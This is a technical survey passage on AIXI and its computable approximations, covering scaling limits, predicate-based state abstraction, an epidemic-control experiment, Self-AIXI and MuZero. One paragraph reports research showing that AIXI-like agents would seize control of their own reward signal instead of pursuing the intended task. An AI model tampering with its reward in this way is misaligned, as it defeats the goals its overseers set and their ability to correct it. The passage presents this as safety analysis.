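Sequences that require a complex predictor are impossible to compute in practice. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose n-th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to produce. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps and uses the first one whose output matches those bits to predict the next. Any environment that people could simulate in practice would meet this condition, so a short program could in principle learn it.

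After n bits of data, the predictor has almost 2<sup>n+1</sup> programs to run, which takes about 4<sup>n+1</sup> steps. This is about 4 trillion steps after 20 bits and 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> after 50. Each new bit quadruples the work, so if computer speed doubled every two years for a century, the predictor could process only 25 more bits, or about one percept in Pacman.

A short program can be very general if it can run for an extremely long time, and Monte Carlo AIXI runs quickly because it is much less general. Suppose a percept bit always copies the action from 50 cycles earlier, and the agent has been acting at random. A one-line program captures this rule, but the agent's context in Pacman covers less than four cycles, so it leaves out the action needed to predict the bit. An agent could do far better than Monte Carlo AIXI and still fall well short of what the theorem allows.

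Legg extends his results to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will lead to it. He also proves that, beyond a certain complexity, a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. He estimates this threshold at around 1,000 bits. If such a proof existed, a short program could find the predictor by searching all proofs in order, so the predictor would have a short description after all. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

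### A poor design and a poor ideal

The scaling problems are good evidence that Monte Carlo AIXI, as published, is a poor way to build capable agents. They are much weaker evidence about whether AIXI is a good ideal, because it could be a useful standard even if no agent can meet it.

Hutter defends AIXI mainly as a "gold standard" at which practical general-purpose programs should aim. He regards it as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, and argues that because the definition is complete, questions about intelligent agents have definite answers that mathematicians can look for.

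Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard argue that AIXI is useful even if trying to approximate it is a dead end. They describe it as the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was defined completely enough for formal proofs. It also resembles future AI systems in an important way, because they too will have to explore and learn their own models of the world. Researchers can therefore use AIXI to find dangerous behaviour before anyone can build such a system.

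Their main example is from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed in 2011 that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing the task it was meant to encourage. Hutter had thought this unlikely for AIXI, because an agent that behaved like a drug addict would die early and collect little reward in the long run, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's analysis. Because AIXI is precisely defined, the two sides can check each other's assumptions. Whether the result applies to a real program depends on how closely that program resembles the model.

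Infinitely fast computers would not remove some objections to AIXI as an ideal, such as Orseau's theorem on exploration and Leike's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal.

Sterkenburg questions whether the AIXI ideal gives practical guidance, at least for prediction. Hutter suggests that existing AI methods can all count as approximations of the universal theory. Sterkenburg replies that this is uninformative because it is true of every computable method. For any predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on its resources so that the predictor is the only program the machine runs within that limit. Even a program that always predicts a 50% chance of a 1 would count as an approximation. Calling Monte Carlo AIXI an approximation of AIXI is therefore no evidence in its favour, and it has to be judged by how well it learns and plans.

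*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that computable approximations based on different universal machines don't always converge in their predictions as data accumulate. Such convergence is the usual reply to worries about the choice of machine. A defender who answers the problem of incomputability by pointing to approximations therefore can't also rely on convergence to make that choice harmless. Someone might instead argue that some universal machines are more natural than others.

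Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to accept that every learning method makes restrictive assumptions and to ask which data those assumptions suit. Monte Carlo AIXI assumes that a small tree over recent bits is enough to predict the next bit. This assumption suits a maze with four squares but not a photograph, and faster computers would not change that.

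## Which changes to the agent have moved the limits?

Because faster computers help little, later researchers have mostly changed the agent itself. They have greatly widened the range of environments it can model, but only by using features that people supplied. They have also replaced some of the search with learning, but tested this only in small domains. None of the AIXI-based agents described below learned from images or sound.

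### What its designers proposed

Veness and colleagues ended their paper with six ideas for scaling the agent up, two for the planner and four for the model.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" suggests replacing the random moves in the planner's rollouts with learned ones. In a preliminary experiment, a CTW predictor learned from the actions that ρUCT chose, and the rollouts used its predictions. This clearly improved results in the Cheese Maze, and results were similar in the other domains tested. If a reward requires ten particular moves and there are four possible moves at each step, about one random rollout in a million finds it. A rollout policy that picks the right move 80% of the time finds it in about 11% of attempts. However, the predictor can learn good moves only after the search has found them.

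They had also run ρUCT in parallel on four to eight processor cores, with promising results, but parallel search brings the same small gains as any other speed-up.

The agent's model can be extended by combining mixtures, because a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture over both model classes. If each gets half the weight, every model's starting weight halves, which adds only ln 2 (about 0.69) to the bound on total squared error. Adding a model class therefore requires little extra experience, although the agent has to compute both mixtures.

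"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" also mentions extensions of CTW. One has no depth limit, but its time per bit can grow with the length of the history. Three others average over larger classes of trees, but take time exponential in the context depth. The paper also suggests predicting units larger than bits.

Later agents made the most use of the remaining idea, a richer notion of context. A suffix tree branches on the most recent bits, but the same algorithm works if the tree branches on the answers to any D yes-or-no questions about the history, called *predicates*. A suffix tree needs about 4.2 million cycles to learn the earlier rule that depends on whether an odd number of the last 20 bits are 1. If the tree's first question is whether that number is odd, it needs two leaves and about eight cycles. But someone has to think of the question and put it near the top of the tree. The tree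 uses its questions in a fixed order, so a useful question that comes after 100 useless ones is as hard to reach as a bit equally far back in the history.

### From histories to states

In *feature reinforcement learning*, which Hutter introduced in 2009, the agent looks for a mapping φ from histories to a manageable number of states. If the states contain everything that matters, the agent can reuse what it has learned whenever a state recurs. Planning would also take far less computation, as in the 4×4 Grid when the agent knows which square it is on.

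Hutter ranked mappings by code length (CL), the number of bits it takes to write something down:

$$\text{Cost}(\varphi)=CL(\text{states}\mid\text{actions})+CL(\text{rewards}\mid\text{states, actions})+CL(\varphi)$$

The best mapping has the lowest total. Its states follow a simple pattern and predict the rewards well, and the mapping itself is short.

This criterion can discard useful information. Suppose each observation shows which of two levers will give a reward next, and that lever is chosen at random each time. If the state includes this information, the states take one bit per cycle to encode and the rewards take none, because the state and action determine them. If the state leaves it out, the states take no bits and the rewards take one. The totals are equal, so the criterion's last term favors the simpler mapping, which leaves the information out, and the agent picks the right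 lever only half the time.

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) therefore drops the first term and judges mappings only by how well they predict rewards. This keeps the useful bit in the lever example.

Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, combines this criterion with trees that branch on predicates, which are yes-or-no questions. Its state is the list of answers to a chosen set of predicates, and it predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. With D predicates, it still computes an exact average over about 2<sup>2<sup>D</sup></sup> trees in time proportional to D. Because states recur, ρUCT can keep its search nodes and their averages for the agent's whole life, so it needs far fewer simulations per decision.

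The remaining problem is choosing the questions. In their largest test, Yang-Zhao and colleagues started with 1,489 predicates, which have about 10<sup>448</sup> possible subsets. They narrowed these down in four steps:

1. For each possible reward, they marked the combinations of state and action that made this reward unusually likely. The threshold depended on how common the reward was, so that rare but important rewards also counted.
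2. They drew 500 random subsets of eight predicates.
3. In each subset, they removed every predicate that made no difference to the marks, using a binary decision diagram (a compact chart of a yes-or-no function).
4. They kept the predicates that survived in at least 90% of the subsets in which they appeared.

This procedure will probably discard two predicates that are informative only in combination, because a given pair has about a 1.3% chance of ever appearing together in 500 subsets of eight.

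Yang-Zhao and colleagues first compared the agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, with U-Tree and a similar method, PARSS-DT, in four small domains. They gave both methods the same candidate questions. Φ-AIXI-CTW matched or beat them in all four domains.

One of these domains, Jackpot, shows how much the questions can contribute. The agent can bet or pass in every cycle. Betting is profitable only when the cycle number is a multiple of certain integers, and the observation is always the same. A suffix tree over recent bits can't directly count cycles. But the candidate questions included whether the number of cycles so far was a multiple of j, for various values of j, so the agent only had to find the right questions.

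### Controlling an epidemic

The largest test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from real email data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity. The network therefore has more than 10<sup>1,222</sup> possible states, compared with 10<sup>60</sup> in Pacman. In every cycle, the agent sees a positive test, a negative test or no test for each person. At two bits per person, one observation takes 2,266 bits, so a 96-bit context would cover at most 48 people's results.

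The agent can do nothing, vaccinate one of five groups, or quarantine between 20% and 100% of the network for one cycle. It loses points for each positive test, quarantined person and vaccination. If it ends the epidemic, it gains 2 points per person.

Φ-AIXI-CTW improved with experience, while U-Tree and PARSS-DT did not. In two further experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues multiplied the penalty for each positive test by ten and varied the strength of the vaccine. The agent learned to quarantine people almost all the time when the vaccine was weak, and ended the epidemic quickly, but when the vaccine was strong it mostly vaccinated and quarantined occasionally.

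The experiment with the weak vaccine was the only one in which they thought its behavior might be optimal. With the strong vaccine, the agent kept vaccinating people who already had the highest level of immunity, which lost points for no benefit. None of the 1,489 predicates gave it enough information to recognize this mistake. When positive tests carried a smaller penalty and the vaccine was weak, its choices looked almost random, although it still did better than chance. The published curves have no error bars, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

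The agent had a good deal of help. The appendices of *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* list the types of question that its designers supplied and how many of each the agent kept:

| What the questions concern | Candidates | Kept with a weak vaccine | Kept with a strong vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate in part of the network | 55 | 8 | 3 |
| Recent change in that rate | 80 | 7 | 9 |
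| How often the agent has recently chosen each action | 693 | 17 | 9 |
| The exact sequence of recent actions | 633 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether rewards are rising | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Infection rate estimated with a model of the disease | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The designers also built knowledge of the network's structure into the agent. Both the questions and the actions grouped people by *betweenness centrality*, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. The agent therefore didn't have to discover that well-connected people matter most, or choose whom to vaccinate one by one. It didn't use the designers' model of how the disease spreads, because none of the 20 questions based on that model were selected.

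The choice of predicates determined whether the agent learned at all. Yang-Zhao and colleagues repeated the two experiments with 30 predicates picked from the same candidates by Random Forest, a standard selection method. The agent's performance did not improve in either experiment, and even declined. Random Forest had chosen predicates about whether rewards were rising instead of ones about changes in the infection rate.

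These results move the modelling limit a long way for problems that people understand well enough to give the agent the right features. The limit remains because the agent can select and combine features but cannot invent them.

### Adding knowledge while the agent runs

Φ-AIXI-CTW fixes its set of predicates at the start, so a missing one can't be added later. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that lets a human operator supply new predicates at any time. The agent builds a new model from these predicates and adds it to its mixture. When the mixture is full, the agent drops the model with the lowest weight.

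When a model is added partway through a run, DynamicHedgeAIXI sets its starting weight as if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture up to that point. Each model's weight is the product of the probabilities it gave to the rewards so far, which shrinks with every cycle. A new model that started with a weight of 1 would therefore outweigh all the others before it had predicted anything.

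Suppose two models started with a weight of 1 each, and their weights have fallen to 0.01 and 0.0025. The mixture's record is the average of the two, 0.00625. If a new model replaces the weaker one, it starts with that weight, which is 38% of the new total. If it inherited the old model's 0.0025 instead, it would have only 20%, and far less if the old model had been very bad.

To choose an action, the agent runs a separate tree search for each model and takes the action with the highest weighted average value. Each search proceeds as if its model were correct, and the weights stay fixed during planning. Unlike Monte Carlo AIXI, the agent therefore cannot account for the benefit of an action that would reveal which of its models is right.

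Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent without a human operator, replacing one of its ten models every 4,000 cycles. Only 5% of the questions in the starting models were informative, and this share rose by 5 percentage points with each new model. Over five runs, the agent did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT in the epidemic and in Taxi, a small grid where it picks up and delivers a passenger. It also improved sooner than a version in which new models inherited the old weights. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, where two questions are enough, it eventually played optimally but was less stable than U-Tree.

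The test shows that the agent can quickly use good questions once it is given them. But the experimenters already had a list of informative questions and released them on a schedule, so the test doesn't show that people can supply such questions.

The planning limit has not moved. Yang-Zhao and colleagues reduced Taxi from its usual 5 × 5 grid to 2 × 5, partly to shorten the horizon it requires. On the smaller grid they used a horizon of 14 cycles, two more than the longest in the original experiments. In the epidemic task the horizon was ten cycles, but with 11 actions and 20 simulations per search, the agent could try each first action only about twice, so almost everything after the first move was a random rollout.

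The agent also still explored at random. Unless the published settings contain a misprint, about 94% of its actions in the epidemic task would have been random even after 60,000 cycles.

Its guarantee has a similar form to the one for Monte Carlo AIXI. Over the agent's life, the total squared error in its value estimates is at most

$$4\,k\,m^3\,r_{\max}^2\ln M$$

where M is the number of models it has ever had and k is the number of times the best one changes. The error still grows with the cube of the horizon m. More importantly, the bound compares the agent with the best models that people gave it, not with the true environment. If all of them are poor, the agent can meet the guarantee and still play badly.

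Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method transfers a "huge burden of learning" to the human expert. They suggest partly automating the generation of candidate questions and running the earlier selection procedure at regular intervals. This would reduce the work, but someone would still have to choose the functions from which the machine builds its questions.

### Training networks on random programs

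Neural networks might provide a broad model class without hand-written questions. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs to *amortize* Solomonoff's method. Training exposes the network to a wide range of possible programs once, and the finished network can then predict each symbol quickly, without searching for a program.

The networks described earlier matched the ideal predictor on data from suffix trees, where CTW computes the ideal predictions with little computation. They fell short on richer tasks, and none of the tests involved planning.

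The amount of training data, 64 million sequences, helps explain the shortfall. With seven equally likely instructions, a particular nine-instruction program comes up once or twice in 64 million random draws, and a particular ten-instruction program usually doesn't come up at all. The better sampler, which made interesting programs 137 times as common, would raise this length limit by two or three instructions. A network can predict the output of most longer programs only if it generalizes from shorter ones.

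Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* is about the robustness of learned universal predictors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes the ideal that training such predictors approximates, in which a learner that sees data from an unknown universal machine spreads its beliefs over many possible machines and updates them as data arrives. This ideal is as incomputable as Solomonoff's, so it isn't a practical algorithm either.

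Training a network in advance moves the difficulty from when the agent is running to when it is being prepared. The network then depends on its training data resembling what it will meet later, which fits Sterkenburg's view that every learning method makes restrictive assumptions. Training may still be worthwhile, because collecting suitable data is often easier than writing down the right questions.

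### Self-AIXI: predicting actions instead of searching for them

Searching is wasteful because the agent discards most of its work after every decision. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, an agent that learns from its past decisions instead. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a second mixture over policies, ζ, to predict its own next action.

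After each action a, the agent updates the weight ω of every policy π by Bayes' rule:

$$\omega_{\text{new}}(\pi)=\omega_{\text{old}}(\pi)\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

After each action, the policies that gave it a high probability gain weight. Suppose one policy goes right 80% of the time, another goes right 20% of the time, and both start with a weight of 0.5. The agent predicts a 50% chance of going right. If it goes right, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction rises to 68%. After another move to the right, it rises to 76%.

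To choose an action, the agent works out how much reward each one would bring if it then behaved as ζ predicts, and takes the best:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here ξ is the mixture over environments and Q is the expected future reward. The formula maximizes only once, while AIXI's formula maximizes once for every cycle up to the horizon. Each choice can improve slightly on what the agent would otherwise have done. The agent then learns to predict the improved choice, and the next decision builds on it.

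Q is now a plain average over simulated futures, so the agent doesn't need exponentially more of them as the horizon grows. With four actions, 400 simulated futures typically estimate each action's value to within 5% of the range of possible totals, whether the horizon is 4 cycles or 400. Each future takes 100 times as long to simulate at the longer horizon.

However, the agent's improvement is slower and less certain, because it considers changing only one action at a time. In the earlier corridor example, with six steps at 1 point each and a reward of 20 in the seventh cycle, AIXI with a horizon of seven starts walking.

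Suppose Self-AIXI predicts that after the first step it would take each further step with 50% probability, and otherwise give up for good. The expected value of the first step is then about −1.3, so the agent stays where it is. It would start walking only if that probability were at least slightly more than two thirds. Each cycle it stands still also increases the weight of policies of standing still.

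Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward, judged by its own beliefs, converges to what AIXI would get. The proof requires two main conditions:

- The class of policies must include Self-AIXI's own policy. They leave open which useful classes do.
- The agent must be "sensible off-policy". Roughly speaking, the reward it would lose through imperfect play after the worst possible next action can be only slightly greater, on average, than after the action it actually takes.

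The second condition requires the ratio between the two losses to be less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the loss after the worst action could be almost twice as large as the other loss, but with γ = 0.99, only about 1% larger. The condition becomes stricter as the agent looks further ahead. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic cases. An agent that stays stuck at the start of the corridor must violate one of the two conditions, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

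The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Its proof shows how small errors can add up over a long horizon. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose choices fall short by β at each step may lose up to 100β in total, even under the most favorable version of the second condition.

Catt and colleagues tested a related idea on a small scale. They took Monte Carlo AIXI and replaced its random rollouts with actions that CTW predicted from the agent's earlier choices, much as Veness and colleagues had done in their preliminary experiment. Each version ran once for 10,000 cycles in five of the original domains, with 500 simulations per action. The table gives the average reward over the last 2,000 cycles:

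| Domain | Random rollouts | Learned rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Cheese Maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

(The Kuhn Poker scores appear to include a constant offset, because no player can average more than 1/18 of a chip per round in the agent's position.)

Learned rollouts did much better in three domains and about equally well in two. In the 4×4 Grid, the agent reached the best possible score, but in Tiger it scored less than half of the 1.12 that Monte Carlo AIXI had reached with more computation and experience.

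The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Only about 2% of the actions were random, whereas in the original experiments the share was 33% for Grid and 88% for Cheese Maze, so the standard agent may have failed because it explored too little. Both versions also used tree search, so the experiment did not test Self-AIXI's own rule for choosing actions. Catt and colleagues left larger practical versions to future work.

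Kim and Lee tested acting without search more directly with AIQI-CTW, which beat Monte Carlo AIXI in three small domains. Both Self-AIXI and AIQI-CTW avoid the exponential computation that search requires by learning about long-term consequences from experience, so they must first get the right experience.

Exploration therefore remains a problem. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a theoretical extension of Self-AIXI, notes that the agent must still explore enough to learn a correct model of the world. It also repeats the claim, contradicted by Orseau's theorem, that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives a positive starting weight.

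*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to several agents that learn about each other. It correctly describes the failure, using the example of a "dogmatic prior", which works much like the false belief in traps that kept Aslanides's agent in its corner. As a remedy, it suggests adding a method of exploration such as Thompson sampling, but the agent would still have to plan over a long horizon.

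### Search with learned values

MuZero, a program from DeepMind that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, combines search with learning on a much larger scale. Its neural networks learn three things that help the search:

- a model that predicts the results of actions
- a policy that suggests which actions are worth trying
- a value function that estimates the future reward from any position

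The policy reduces the branching factor. If it narrows eight continuations per cycle down to two, the same number of simulations can search three times as deep. The value function replaces rollouts, so the search can account for rewards it doesn't reach. In the corridor, a four-cycle search includes only a loss of 4 points. If the agent has learned that the remaining walk is worth 18, the search's estimate becomes the full gain of 14.

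MuZero trains its policy to predict the actions its searches selected most often, so later searches start from better suggestions. Catt and colleagues regard this as a form of self-prediction and developed Self-AIXI partly to give such methods a theoretical basis.

MuZero also handles large percepts better than suffix trees do, because its model has to predict rewards, values and good actions, but not every pixel of the next image. Yang-Zhao and colleagues dropped the code length of the states from Hutter's criterion for a similar reason.

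But MuZero lacks several of AIXI's guarantees. It fits one model to its data instead of weighing all the models in a class, so the bound on total prediction error doesn't apply. Its simulations don't include what the agent would learn from a new percept, so nothing in the search itself favors an action for the information it would provide. Catt and colleagues note that people adopted its method of training on its own search results for purely heuristic reasons, with little theory about when it leads to optimal behavior.

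Monte Carlo AIXI keeps only some of these guarantees. Catt and colleagues list it as Bayes-optimal, but this holds only within its small model class, with unlimited simulations and a horizon that covers the agent's whole life. With 500 simulations and a horizon of four cycles, it too had to explore at random. MuZero therefore gives up less in practice than the comparison with AIXI suggests.

MuZero's approach also depends on training data. The agent can learn that the rest of the corridor is worth 18 points only after it has reached the end, which rarely happens with random play.
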